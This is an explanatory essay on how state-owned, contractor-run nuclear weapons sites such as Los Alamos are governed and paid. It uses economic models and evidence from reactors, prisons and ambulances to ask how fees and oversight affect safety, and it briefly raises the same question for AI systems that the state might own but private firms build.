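# State-owned, privately run: safety incentives in strategic technology programmes

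## What it means for the state to own a facility and a firm to run it

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a private body (a company, university or consortium) hires the staff and manages the daily work. The United States has designed and built its nuclear weapons this way since the 1940s. The *owner* is the department or agency that owns the facility, sets its goals and pays for it, and the *operator* is the body under contract to run it.

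### Los Alamos, clause by clause

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear warheads and makes some of their parts. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the US Department of Energy. Triad National Security runs the laboratory. Triad is a company whose members are the research non-profit Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), which is public, sets out the terms between the agency and Triad. It became Triad's contract in June 2018, and NNSA has amended it more than 200 times since.

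Triad owns almost nothing on the site. It cannot buy or lease land without written authority from NNSA's contracting officer, the only official who can change the contract, and it must transfer its obligations to a successor if NNSA tells it to. Triad supplies the workforce. The laboratory has about 12,800 permanent staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), and under the contract they are employees of Triad, not the government.

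Each year NNSA draws up a plan that sets the operator's goals and explains how it will judge the results. The two sides try to agree on the measures, but if they fail, NNSA issues the plan anyway. Under *cost reimbursement*, NNSA, as the owner, covers the operator's allowable expenses, whatever they turn out to be. It also pays a *fee*, which is in effect the operator's profit. In the sixth year of operations, on an estimated cost of $2.18 billion, Triad could earn a fee of up to $49.7 million, or about 2.3 per cent, and it received $47.2 million. Part of that was fixed, and the rest was *award fee*, which depends on NNSA's yearly judgement of performance.

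Some contracts also reward good work with extra years, known as an *award term*. Triad's contract has a similar arrangement, with a base period of five years followed by up to five one-year extensions. NNSA alone decides whether to take up each extension, and it must consider Triad's record, among other things.

The state bears most of the liability for a nuclear accident because the contract includes an *indemnity*, a promise that the state will pay the operator's liability. NNSA's other spending obligations under the contract lapse if Congress has not appropriated the money, but the contract exempts the indemnity from this condition. However, each of Triad's three members guarantees Triad's performance of the whole contract.

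The owner supervises the operator through a *field office*, made up of its own staff stationed at the site. Triad must give NNSA's overseers complete access to buildings, information and people. But a few thousand documents and a few dozen inspectors cannot cover a laboratory of this size, so the owner also relies on the *contractor assurance system*, the operator's own system for finding, reporting and correcting its failings. Triad must assess itself and fix what it finds whether or not NNSA has looked.

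The contract also contains a simple *safety commitment*, a promise to keep a safeguard, or to stop work under stated conditions, even when this delays delivery. Triad must immediately stop any activity that puts workers, the public or the environment in imminent danger, and any federal or contractor employee may give the order to stop.

No contract can foresee everything that may come up in a plutonium laboratory. The right to decide whatever the contract leaves open is called *residual control*, and on paper NNSA holds most of it. NNSA has the final say on the yearly plan, the size of the award fee and extensions, and it can rewrite many clauses when law or policy changes. Triad's knowledge offsets this control, because its staff work in the building and NNSA can use its rights only over matters it has heard about.

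### Three neighbouring arrangements

The state could run such places itself, and it does run one part of the weapons system. Roughly 300 federal agents drive warheads and nuclear materials between sites in special lorries, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their superiors can give them orders directly. At Los Alamos, the contract limits what officials can tell Triad to do. If an NNSA official asks for something outside the agreed scope, Triad must notify the contracting officer and wait for a formal change before acting.

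Ordinary procurement also differs in who bears the risk of cost overruns. A ministry that buys lorries describes the lorry, agrees a price and leaves the manufacturer to build it in its own factory and bear any overrun. Nobody can describe ten years of weapons research so exactly. When Triad's work falls short, NNSA can require Triad to redo it for no additional fee, but the government normally still pays the cost of the second attempt.

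At a regulated private plant, such as a commercial nuclear power station, a company owns the reactor and earns its money by selling electricity. It needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal body that does not need the electricity and has no stake in the company's deadlines. At Los Alamos, by contrast, NNSA is the customer, the owner and the chief safety overseer. An independent board also monitors safety at the weapons sites, but its role is advisory.

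A state-owned plant can be subject to an outside regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, makes tritium for warheads in its power reactors, and it needed the commission's approval before it could load more of the rods that produce the gas. The weapons laboratories have no outside regulator because the government set them up that way, and a GOCO doesn't require this.

### The "what" and the "how"

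The operator of Los Alamos works under a *management and operating contract*, the long-term US contract for running a whole government site. The Department of Energy carries out 90 per cent of its mission through such contracts, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

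In theory, the government decides what it needs and by when, and the operator works out how. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), by a panel that Congress asked to study the weapons sites, sets out this principle. It cites a case where the principle was working, in which NNSA had given Los Alamos clear latitude over how to restart production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads.

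In practice the line between "what" and "how" shifts. The laboratories help to define the "what", because they know better than anyone in Washington what is technically possible, and the owner sets many rules about the "how". The panel cited 91 rules on security, safety, staffing and other matters that NNSA, with help from its operators, had listed as burdensome; 72 per cent of them came from the department and NNSA themselves rather than from other federal law or contract reporting. Some bench scientists told the panel they did not know whose approval they needed for particular actions. The "what" and "how" formula seems to be an aspiration that each side invokes when it feels the other is interfering. It is hard to apply to safety, because the safety of a plutonium line depends mostly on how it is run.

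Los Alamos also has the legal status of a *federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC), a privately run research body with a long-term, unusually close relationship to one agency, which expects disinterested advice from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) counted 42 of them under 12 federal agencies, with 16 at the Department of Energy. An agency may create one only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The centre gets access to government and commercial secrets that ordinary contractors do not. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and avoid using its privileged position to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

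The relationship is meant to be long-term. Each contract runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Long tenure is meant to let advisers deliver bad news without fearing for next year's contract. All three of NNSA's laboratories have this status, but its four production plants do not, even though they also run under management and operating contracts.

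### From a one-dollar fee to the Atomic Energy Commission

This arrangement began as wartime improvisation. The Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build an atomic bomb, built large plants and laboratories and looked for organisations to staff them. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the University of Chicago ran one at Argonne. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War, and it wanted to avoid the same charge again. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946.

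W. Kenneth Davis, in *GOCO History in DOE*, thought that recruiting the necessary managers, scientists and engineers as government employees would probably have been nearly impossible, even in wartime, and that trying would have slowed everything down. In 1947 Congress transferred the weapons programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept the contractors already doing the work and soon added more. Brookhaven National Laboratory, requested by a group of north-eastern universities, was running a year after they first met to discuss the idea.

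Davis had directed reactor development at the commission in the 1950s, so he was defending a system he helped to run, and Brookhaven's speed does not show how fast a government laboratory would have moved. But the point about recruitment is still relevant. Federal limits on pay and hiring mostly do not bind contractors, and the Congressional Research Service cites that flexibility as a reason for using such centres, both then and now.

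The size of the fee has changed. A one-dollar fee removes the profit motive almost completely. While the University of California ran Los Alamos alone, its annual fee stayed below $10 million. NNSA later put the contract out to competition and raised the fee to about $60 million to attract industrial bidders, as the agency explained to the committee behind the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

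### The system today

NNSA's operators employ about 60,000 people, most of them at eight sites, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The Congressional Research Service obtained the staff figures below, which are for October 2024.

| Site | Main work | Permanent staff | Companies and universities behind the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Non-nuclear parts, weapon engineering | 14,200 | Honeywell |
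| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Warhead design, plutonium pits | 12,800 | Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Warhead design | 8,600 | Bechtel, University of California, BWX Technologies, URS, Battelle |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Non-nuclear parts | 6,950 | Honeywell |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Uranium and lithium parts | 6,800 | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC |
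| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium, future pit production | 6,400 | Fluor, Honeywell, Huntington Ingalls |
| Pantex, Texas | Warhead assembly and dismantling | 4,600 | BWX Technologies, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M |
| Nevada National Security Site | Experiments with high-hazard materials | 3,240 | Honeywell, Jacobs, Huntington Ingalls |

The same few names keep turning up. Honeywell alone has a part in running four of the eight sites.

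Congress gave NNSA $25.4 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, plus a separate $3.9 billion from a 2025 law, and the agency asked for $32.8 billion for 2027. Congress had not settled the 2027 amount by mid-July 2026. The armed services committees of both houses had backed roughly the full request, but the House Appropriations Committee had approved only $27.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The request would fund 1,992 federal staff, about one for every thirty contractor workers. The federal payroll takes roughly 2 per cent of the agency's budget.

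Other owners also use this arrangement. The Army owns ammunition plants that firms run for it, and the Department of Homeland Security has used a Battelle subsidiary to run its high-containment biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

### Who wants what, and who gets hurt

A clause on organisational culture in the Los Alamos contract illustrates the difficulty. It obliges Triad to balance timely delivery with safe and secure operations. Within six months of taking over, Triad had to work with NNSA on a schedule for making 30 plutonium pits a year by 2026, and to list ways of going faster. In the same six months it had to review every outstanding criticality safety evaluation for the plutonium building, the studies that check whether a nuclear chain reaction could start there by accident. The owner wanted both, and it also grades Triad's performance and decides how much of the award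 fee to pay.

A missed delivery is obvious within the year, but the effects of a thinner safety margin may not appear for decades, by which time the operator may have left. Most of the harm falls on workers, neighbours and taxpayers, who are not parties to the contract. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the Department of Energy is still cleaning up 15 sites after decades of weapons production and nuclear research. The department estimates that the remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion (GAO 2026). The auditor has listed the department's oversight of its contractors as a high-risk government activity since 1990.

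Operators are not necessarily reckless. A congressional panel complained in 2014 that oversight pushed people towards delay and excessive caution, and staff at the sites told the National Academies panel that they avoided risks because they expected to be blamed for any problem. The National Research Council committee found no evidence that the larger fees had distorted the management of research, although it was examining the quality of science, not safety. An operator may be too cautious about anything an inspector can report this year and still give too little weight to a rare disaster that nobody is measuring. More paperwork would only correct carelessness about the things inspectors can report.

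People are asking this question again about AI because some policy writers now argue that the state should own the most powerful systems, while most of the people able to build them work for private companies. A government that copied the model of the nuclear laboratories would again be relying on a builder for safety while also paying it to deliver the systems.

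## Choosing between a private operator, a non-profit and the state's own staff

A government has to decide who will run the facility before it can set a fee or write a safety clause. It can hire a company, hire a university or another non-profit, or put its own employees in charge. The best-known economic analysis of this choice starts from the fact that no contract can describe everything that matters, the same problem that residual control addresses at Los Alamos.

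In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a contractor to do so. They argue that the choice would make no difference if the government could write a complete contract, because it could then hold employees and contractors to the same terms. The choice matters because of what the contract leaves out. They apply the argument mainly to prisons, where a contract can fix the number of meals a day but can hardly specify when a guard may use force.

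### A model of cost-cutting

In the model, one manager runs one facility for a government, and the two agree a price for a basic service. The manager can then make two kinds of change that the contract neither requires nor forbids. Effort *e* cuts costs by c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by b(e). Effort *i* improves quality, and the improvement is worth β(i) after any extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it to a court, so they cannot write it into the contract.

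Whoever controls the facility has the right to approve changes. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving while the government bears the loss of quality. But the government will pay extra for better quality only if the two sides strike a new bargain, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally. As a result, a private owner cuts costs too much and puts too little effort into quality.

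A public employee needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government counts the lost quality before it agrees, so the two sides bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e). But the government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If λ is the share of the gain that would be lost if the employee left, the employee receives λ/2 of the total gain. Because this is at most half, public employees put too little effort into both kinds of change.

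The table shows what the manager maximises in each case and the resulting conditions. A prime marks the gain from a little more effort. The manager adds effort until the part of that gain he or she takes into account falls to one, the cost of the extra effort.

| | What the manager maximises | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
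| Private owner | c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

It follows that private provision always costs less. Its quality may be better or worse, because a private owner skimps on quality more than a public employee does but also makes more improvements.

### The model in numbers

Suppose that cost-cutting saves c(e) = 4√e and does damage worth b(e) = 3√e, and leave quality improvement aside for the moment. The net gain to society before effort is √e. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage never tapers off as effort rises, whereas here it does. The simpler curve is harmless, because the net gain still flattens out.)

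A private owner maximises 4√e − e, so 2/√e = 1 and e = 4. The effort saves 8, does damage worth 6 and costs 4, which leaves society with 8 − 6 − 4 = −2. The owner gains 4 and the government loses 6. A government that anticipates this can offer a lower price, but that only changes who bears the loss. Paying the owner to drop the change afterwards doesn't help either, because the owner would want at least 8 to give up something that costs the government 6.

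Suppose a public employee captures a quarter of the net gain (λ = ½). The employee maximises ¼√e − e, which gives √e = 1/8 and e = 1/64. Society gains 1/8 − 1/64, or about +0.11. The optimal effort maximises √e − e, which gives e = ¼ and a gain of +0.25. The public employee makes only one-sixteenth of the optimal effort, but the result is still much better than the private owner's.

Either of two changes to the numbers reverses the ranking. In the second row below, the damage falls from 3√e to √e. In the third, the damage is again 3√e, but the manager can also improve quality by β(i) = 6√i.

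| Case | Private owner | Public employee | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage, no scope to improve quality | −2 | +0.11 | +0.25 |
| Light damage, no scope to improve quality | +2 | +0.98 | +2.25 |
| Heavy damage, large scope to improve quality | +4.75 | +4.05 | +9.25 |

With these curves and no scope for improvement, private ownership is better if the damage is less than three-sevenths (about 43 per cent) of the saving. Hart and colleagues put refuse collection in the light-damage group, because a badly maintained lorry does little harm. They judged prisons, especially maximum-security ones, to be closer to the first row.

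One argument for having private firms supply weapons is that innovation matters enormously in weapons design, and a government can limit the damage from cost-cutting by specifying how a weapon must perform. This argument applies much less to the building where people handle the plutonium, because a warhead can meet its specification even if the workers who made it took risks that nobody recorded.

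### How well the model fits a government-owned site

In the model, the private party owns or at least controls the asset. Hart and colleagues note in a footnote that a company with the right to run a state-owned prison for a number of years would have residual control during that time. Triad also runs a state-owned facility, Los Alamos, but NNSA has kept most of the residual control rights, so Triad falls somewhere between the model's private owner and its public employee.

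Cost reimbursement makes Triad even less like the model's private owner. The model's manager pays the running costs and keeps any savings, while most of Triad's savings go back to the government. If an operator in the first example keeps only a share *s* of the savings, it maximises 4s√e − e, chooses e = 4s², and leaves society with a gain of 2s − 4s². At s = 1 the gain is −2, as under the private owner. At s = ¼ it is +0.25, the optimum. At s = 0, which is full reimbursement, the operator has no motive either to skimp or to be thrifty, so it makes no effort and the gain is zero.

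An operator that earns part of its fee by delivering on time has a reason to take a shortcut that saves a month, even if it saves no money. This incentive is easy to overstate, because the fees are small relative to the budgets. In a review of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015) put the average available award fee at 1.76 per cent of a laboratory's budget from the department. They thought that operators might also want to serve the country, enhance their reputations or gain access to good technical staff. But concern for reputation can encourage operators to deliver on time as well as to work safely.

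A more serious difficulty is that the owner may also be in a hurry. Public employment protects quality in the model because the government counts all the damage, b(e), before it approves a change. Hart and colleagues begin with an official who represents society perfectly, and later consider officials who are corrupt, lazy or looking for votes, but they do not work through the case of an honest agency in a hurry. Such an agency would also undercount the damage, and its own employees would then have the same reasons to cut corners as a contractor. Taking the work in-house would not help much if the owner had set the deadline.

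The model also assumes that the government can see the damage, even if it cannot prove it. At a hazardous site, the operator may be the only party that knows about the damage, and a right to refuse a change is of little use if the operator never asks for permission. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that a company called Esmor ran for the US immigration service. Esmor had won the contract by bidding well below a rival, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but Esmor found that it could comply by hiring former warehouse guards. It then failed to give its guards the training that the contract required.

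The immigration service had officials on site, much as NNSA has a field office at Los Alamos. Esmor told its guards not to share information with them, and once encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. In June 1995, some months after that complaint, the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The service's own inquiry also found that the service had not used all its powers to enforce the contract.

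The model is also too favourable to private operators of dangerous sites because it assumes that the harm from cost-cutting, b(e), never exceeds the saving, c(e), although the economists say that cases where it does are easy to analyse. A skipped check in a plutonium building might save an afternoon and contribute to an accident that closes the building for years. Where the harm can exceed the saving, the argument for keeping control with someone who bears the damage is stronger.

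### What an outside operator brings

Defenders of contractor operation usually start with recruitment. The laboratories are free from federal limits on pay and hiring, which gives them an advantage over government departments but not equality with private industry. The National Academies panel heard in 2020 that in several key areas more than 40 per cent of technical staff at NNSA's laboratories had been there for less than five years, and that companies and even some universities could offer more attractive pay and benefits.

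The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works on fossil fuels, is the only laboratory the Energy Department runs with its own employees. Glauthier and colleagues judged that its research had not consistently matched that of the best contractor-run laboratories. They wanted the department to consider handing the research to a contractor, though they acknowledged strong local opposition from elected officials and unions. Factors other than who employs the staff may explain the gap. Only about 10 per cent of the laboratory's funding supports its own research, while the rest goes elsewhere or pays for managing programmes, and one director oversees all of it. The quality and output of its research also rose while it worked with a group of nearby universities, with no change in who employed its staff. The comparison concerns only research, so it has no bearing on whether state employees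 run hazardous operations more or less safely.

Industrial skill is a stronger reason to choose a private operator for some sites than for others. The National Academies panel visited a laboratory and a production plant that were under the same corporate parent. The parent's own business was production, and it had no substantial research laboratories. Its methods worked very well at the plant, but it was much less successful in bringing its culture to the laboratory. A parent's skills also help only if it gets involved. Glauthier and colleagues complained that the department's contracts secured good laboratory managers but did little to involve the managers' parent organisations.

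An outside operator may also find it easier to tell the government that a plan will not work. FFRDC status exists partly to encourage such candour, but a laboratory's operator still depends on the agency for its fee and its next extension. The National Academies panel found that some senior NNSA officials described the laboratories as trusted advisers, while others described them as contractors much like any other. A laboratory therefore has some reason to be careful when advising an official who may see it as just another contractor.

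These benefits depend on the owner leaving the operator some freedom. Glauthier and colleagues counted at least five layers of departmental oversight above the laboratories, and the National Academies panel warned that too many audits and data requests can cancel out the advantage of using contractors. A government that removes some of the operator's freedom after each scandal may end up paying a fee for flexibility it no longer gets.

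Operating a facility directly also requires skills that the state may have lost. Glauthier and colleagues found that the Energy Department lacked the career development to build a technically able federal workforce, and that too few headquarters staff had worked in the field. A department with that weakness would struggle either to run a laboratory or to supervise someone else running one, so outsourcing does not solve the problem. Britain has returned to state operation at some of its nuclear sites, so the change is possible, but a state has to find or keep the people to do it.

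Politics can distort the choice in either direction. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a valuable contract than a manager will for a job with no security. A politician who relies on the votes of public employees will privatise too little.

### Non-profits

A non-profit has no shareholders to collect what it saves, so its managers have less reason to put cost savings, c(e), ahead of everything else. Universities can also attract researchers who would not want to work for an engineering company. The National Academies panel saw this as a strength of academic parent organisations, and finance, personnel and project management as strengths of corporate ones.

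Non-profit status guarantees less than it seems to. The three organisations behind Triad are all non-profits or state universities, but its fee still depends partly on its performance. A university may also want to keep a prestigious contract as much as a company wants to keep a profitable one, and that could make either slow to report bad news.

The American laboratories have different kinds of operator, but it is hard to isolate the operator's effect on safety by comparing them. Charles Curtis, John McTague and David Cheney counted nine large laboratories in *Fixing the National Laboratory System* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997). Universities ran four, Lockheed Martin three and other non-profits two. Some of the nine designed weapons while others mainly did basic science or environmental work, so a difference in their safety records could easily have come from the work rather than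 the operator.

### Reactors that changed hands

The most encouraging evidence about profit and safety comes from commercial nuclear power. When the United States opened up its electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors the utilities sold with the change at those they kept, a method called difference-in-differences.

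Safety improved at the reactors with new owners. These reactors had fewer unplanned changes in power (which indicate a malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman acknowledges that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The reactors also generated more electricity. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram put the increase at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) also found a substantial increase with extra years of data.

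Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event can shut down a reactor for a long time, and a company selling power at market prices loses a lot of money each day the reactor is down. The utilities could pass their costs on through regulated prices, so they had less reason to avoid shutdowns. If this is right, a stronger profit motive made the owners more careful.

The improvement looks less certain after a replication. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors of data and method in the analysis of emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Even on the sceptical reading, the new owners did not make the measured record worse, which counts against the view that profit must damage safety.

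Evidence from these reactors applies only loosely to a weapons laboratory. Private investors owned most of the reactors both before and after the sales, so the study compares weak and strong profit incentives and offers little evidence about state employees. An idle reactor earns nothing, whereas an operator on cost reimbursement still recovers its costs when a building closes and risks only part of its fee. In that respect Triad resembles the old utilities more than the companies that replaced them.

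Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strong regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Commercial reactors have such a regulator, but the weapons laboratories do not. Her measures cannot directly capture the risk of a catastrophe, and she warns that the owner of a plant facing closure might skip repairs, with no future profits to protect. An operator that expects to lose its contract could have the same incentive.

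Results from American reactors may not even hold for reactors elsewhere. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found large and persistent differences between countries in how reliably their reactors run. American plants were much more reliable than those in other rich countries, including some that reformed their markets earlier.

### Prisons and ambulances

Prisons are closer to the original model. When Hart and colleagues wrote, they had little evidence beyond estimates that private prisons cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mostly because they paid lower wages. A comparison of three Tennessee prisons over 15 months found 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in the private prison, against 21 and 51 in the two state prisons, but the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

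The strongest later study is from Mississippi. Comparing prisoners in private and public prisons directly would be misleading, because the state might send different kinds of people to each. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, avoided this problem by using the dates between 1996 and 2004 when private prisons opened, expanded or closed. Mississippi filled new private beds within two weeks, so timing strongly affected a prisoner's chance of going to a private prison. Among the 26,593 prisoners studied, those in private prisons served about 90 days more, on an average stay of roughly two years.

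The state paid the companies for each occupied bed, so they gained from every extra day a prisoner stayed. A parole board of five state employees decided when to release prisoners, but it took their conduct into account. In private prisons, 46 per cent of inmates had at least one citation for breaking rules, compared with 18 per cent in public prisons. Some of the gap reflects differences between the prisoners, but a private prisoner remained 9 to 14 per cent more likely to have a citation after Mukherjee adjusted for these differences. The study does not show whether private prisoners behaved worse, perhaps under cheaper and less experienced guards, or whether the guards wrote more reports for the same behaviour.

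The extra days offset about 48 per cent of what Mississippi saved by using private prisons. The effect on reoffending is unclear, ranging from a fall of 5.7 percentage points to a rise of 9.1. Earlier studies also disagree about reoffending, and Mukherjee points out that they did not properly account for how states choose which prisoners to send to private prisons.

A weapons laboratory has no equivalent of payment per bed, so the 90 days can't be used to estimate the size of any effect there. The mechanism is more relevant. Mississippi kept the formal decision but still got a worse result because it relied on records written by the operator's staff. NNSA likewise relies partly on information from Triad when it decides on Triad's fee.

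Ambulances in Stockholm provide a cleaner test of whether contractors neglect what a contract does not measure, because patients there get a public or private ambulance more or less at random. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that private ambulances cost less and did better on response times, which the contracts covered. However, patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 per cent more likely to die within three years, and the evidence suggested that the companies had saved money on staff quality. This is almost exactly what Hart and colleagues predicted. It is still unclear whether better contracts would solve the problem. The Swedish research institute IFN has set up a project to find out, using a later change in Stockholm's requirements.

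By contrast, Bergman and colleagues studied Swedish elderly care from 1990 to 2009 and found that opening it to private providers reduced deaths, according to the Healthcare Economist blog. But competition increased at the same time, and the model also predicts better results when customers can judge quality and switch providers. A government with only one plutonium laboratory cannot quickly switch to another.

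### When each choice makes sense

The state's own staff are the best choice when a shortcut could do far more harm than it saves and officials cannot describe or observe it from outside. They also suit work where the orders change constantly. Hart and colleagues give the example of foreign policy, where a private contractor could demand more money each time the government changed its policy. The federal agents who drive American warheads around the country do a job of this kind. But the state must be able to recruit people who understand the work, and the agency in charge must be willing to accept a delay when they ask for one.

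A company has the advantage when production resembles its existing business, the owner can inspect the product, and better methods are worth a lot. Hausman's evidence on reactors suggests that for hazardous work, an accident or a shutdown should also cost the company more than it could save by being careless, and someone with no stake in meeting the deadline should be able to order the shutdown. Without these conditions, the owner is relying heavily on the company's good character.

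The argument for a university or another non-profit is strongest for open-ended research and technical advice, where nobody can specify a good result in advance. It is weaker for construction or manufacturing. Los Alamos now has to do both kinds of work under a single operator. A government with several sites can choose a different kind of operator for each one, but no kind will perfectly suit a site like Los Alamos.

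## Setting the operator's fee

The owner reimburses the operator's costs, so the fee is the owner's main way to reward a particular quality, such as speed, thrift or care. American owners use four kinds of reward, often several in one contract.

### Four ways to pay

The two sides agree a *fixed fee* in advance, and the operator receives it however the year goes. This gives the operator no reason to rush, but also no reason to save money. NASA moved its Jet Propulsion Laboratory to a fixed fee in about 2009, and the laboratory's staff told Glauthier and colleagues that the change had cut bureaucracy. The laboratory still has a reason to do well, because NASA can increase or reduce its research money.

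An *incentive fee* follows a formula. Suppose the owner and operator agree a target cost of $1 billion, a fee of $60 million and a 30 per cent share for the operator of any saving or overrun. If the operator finishes for $900 million, it earns $90 million. If it spends $1.1 billion, it earns $30 million. A formula can also use dates, adding or deducting a stated amount for each month gained or lost. Nobody has to judge the work at the end, provided someone can describe the finished job at the start.

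Award fee and award term depend on the owner's judgement, so the owner can consider things that no formula would capture, such as whether managers listen to their safety staff. The owner can also judge the operator too leniently.

One contract can combine several types of fee. NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (2024) lists an award-fee pool of $119.6 million for running the Y-12 and Pantex weapons plants. A project to build a uranium-processing facility carried another $3 million in award fee and $6.5 million in incentive fee, and the operator also received a fixed fee of $1.5 million.

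### From plan to payment

NNSA's yearly plan for Lawrence Livermore in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, divides an award-fee pool of $59.8 million among six goals. Nuclear weapons work accounts for 40 per cent, "mission enablement" and leadership for 15 per cent each, and global nuclear security, science and construction for 10 per cent each.

The agency gives the operator feedback twice a year, drawing on inspections, audits and the contractor assurance system. At the end of the year the operator assesses its own performance in writing and may ask to meet the fee-determining official, who sets the amount. NNSA rates each goal and then the year as a whole, using the dollar weights only as guidelines. An "excellent" operator earns 91 to 100 per cent of the pool, a "very good" one 76 to 90, a "good" one 51 to 75, a "satisfactory" one no more than 50 and an "unsatisfactory" one nothing.

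Safety shares an objective with quality and waste management. That objective is one of seven under the mission enablement goal, alongside computer networks, legal advice and procurement. If the seven counted equally, which the plan does not require, the one containing safety would be worth about $1.3 million, or 2 per cent of the pool. That figure understates safety's importance, because the operator must also do its weapons work safely and a serious accident can limit its ratings. But NNSA lists a missed delivery to the Department of Defense as a "significant issue", along with a death and an accidental nuclear chain reaction.

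Operations used to count for more in Livermore's evaluation. They made up 35 per cent of it before 2013, according to *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013), a review by the National Academy of Public Administration that Congress requested. NNSA then adopted a plan that gave 30 per cent to a goal combining safety, security and infrastructure, and some NNSA officials worried that this reduced the importance of operations. The nearest equivalent today, enablement plus construction, carries 25 per cent at Livermore and still carries 30 per cent at Los Alamos.

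### Why a strong reward can backfire

Putting more money at stake can worsen performance when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, a teacher receives a bonus when pupils do well in tests of basic skills. The bonus makes the teacher work harder at those skills, but it also takes time away from curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a larger fee for delivery at a weapons site could draw effort away from safety, because delivery can be measured but much of the safety margin cannot.

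Their model, applied to an operator, works as follows. The operator divides its effort between delivery, t₁, and safety, t₂, at a cost to itself of C(t₁, t₂). The owner receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂) but can measure only delivery, as x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². The owner pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of x, and r is the operator's dislike of risk. The rate that leaves the two sides best off together is

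α = [B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂)] / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on delivery and on safety, respectively, is worth to the owner. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task gets harder as effort on it increases, and C₁₂ shows how quickly extra effort on one task makes the other harder. The denominator reflects a familiar reason for weak incentives, that people dislike having their pay depend on luck. The newer idea is in the numerator, where the owner has to subtract the value of the safety effort that a reward for delivery drives out.

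Suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = ½, so the two tasks compete for the same people. Raising α by one unit adds 4/3 units of delivery effort and removes 2/3 of a unit of safety effort. If safety effort is worth twice as much to the owner (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2), the numerator is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the best reward for delivery is zero, even if the owner can measure delivery perfectly. If the two kinds of effort are worth the same, the best rate with perfect measurement is ½, half the rate if delivery were the only task.

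The result depends on the two tasks competing. If tidy, well-planned work makes both easier, C₁₂ is negative and the owner should reward delivery more strongly. The result also depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and divide it as the employer asks. An operator that neglects safety unless paid specifically for it will also neglect it under a fixed fee.

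Holmstrom and Milgrom also apply the argument to ownership. People who run someone else's asset do not benefit from preserving its value, so a strong reward for output encourages them to neglect it. Fast-food chains seem to follow this logic. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Like those managers, the operator of a state-owned plutonium building runs an asset it does not own.

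### An invented fee pool

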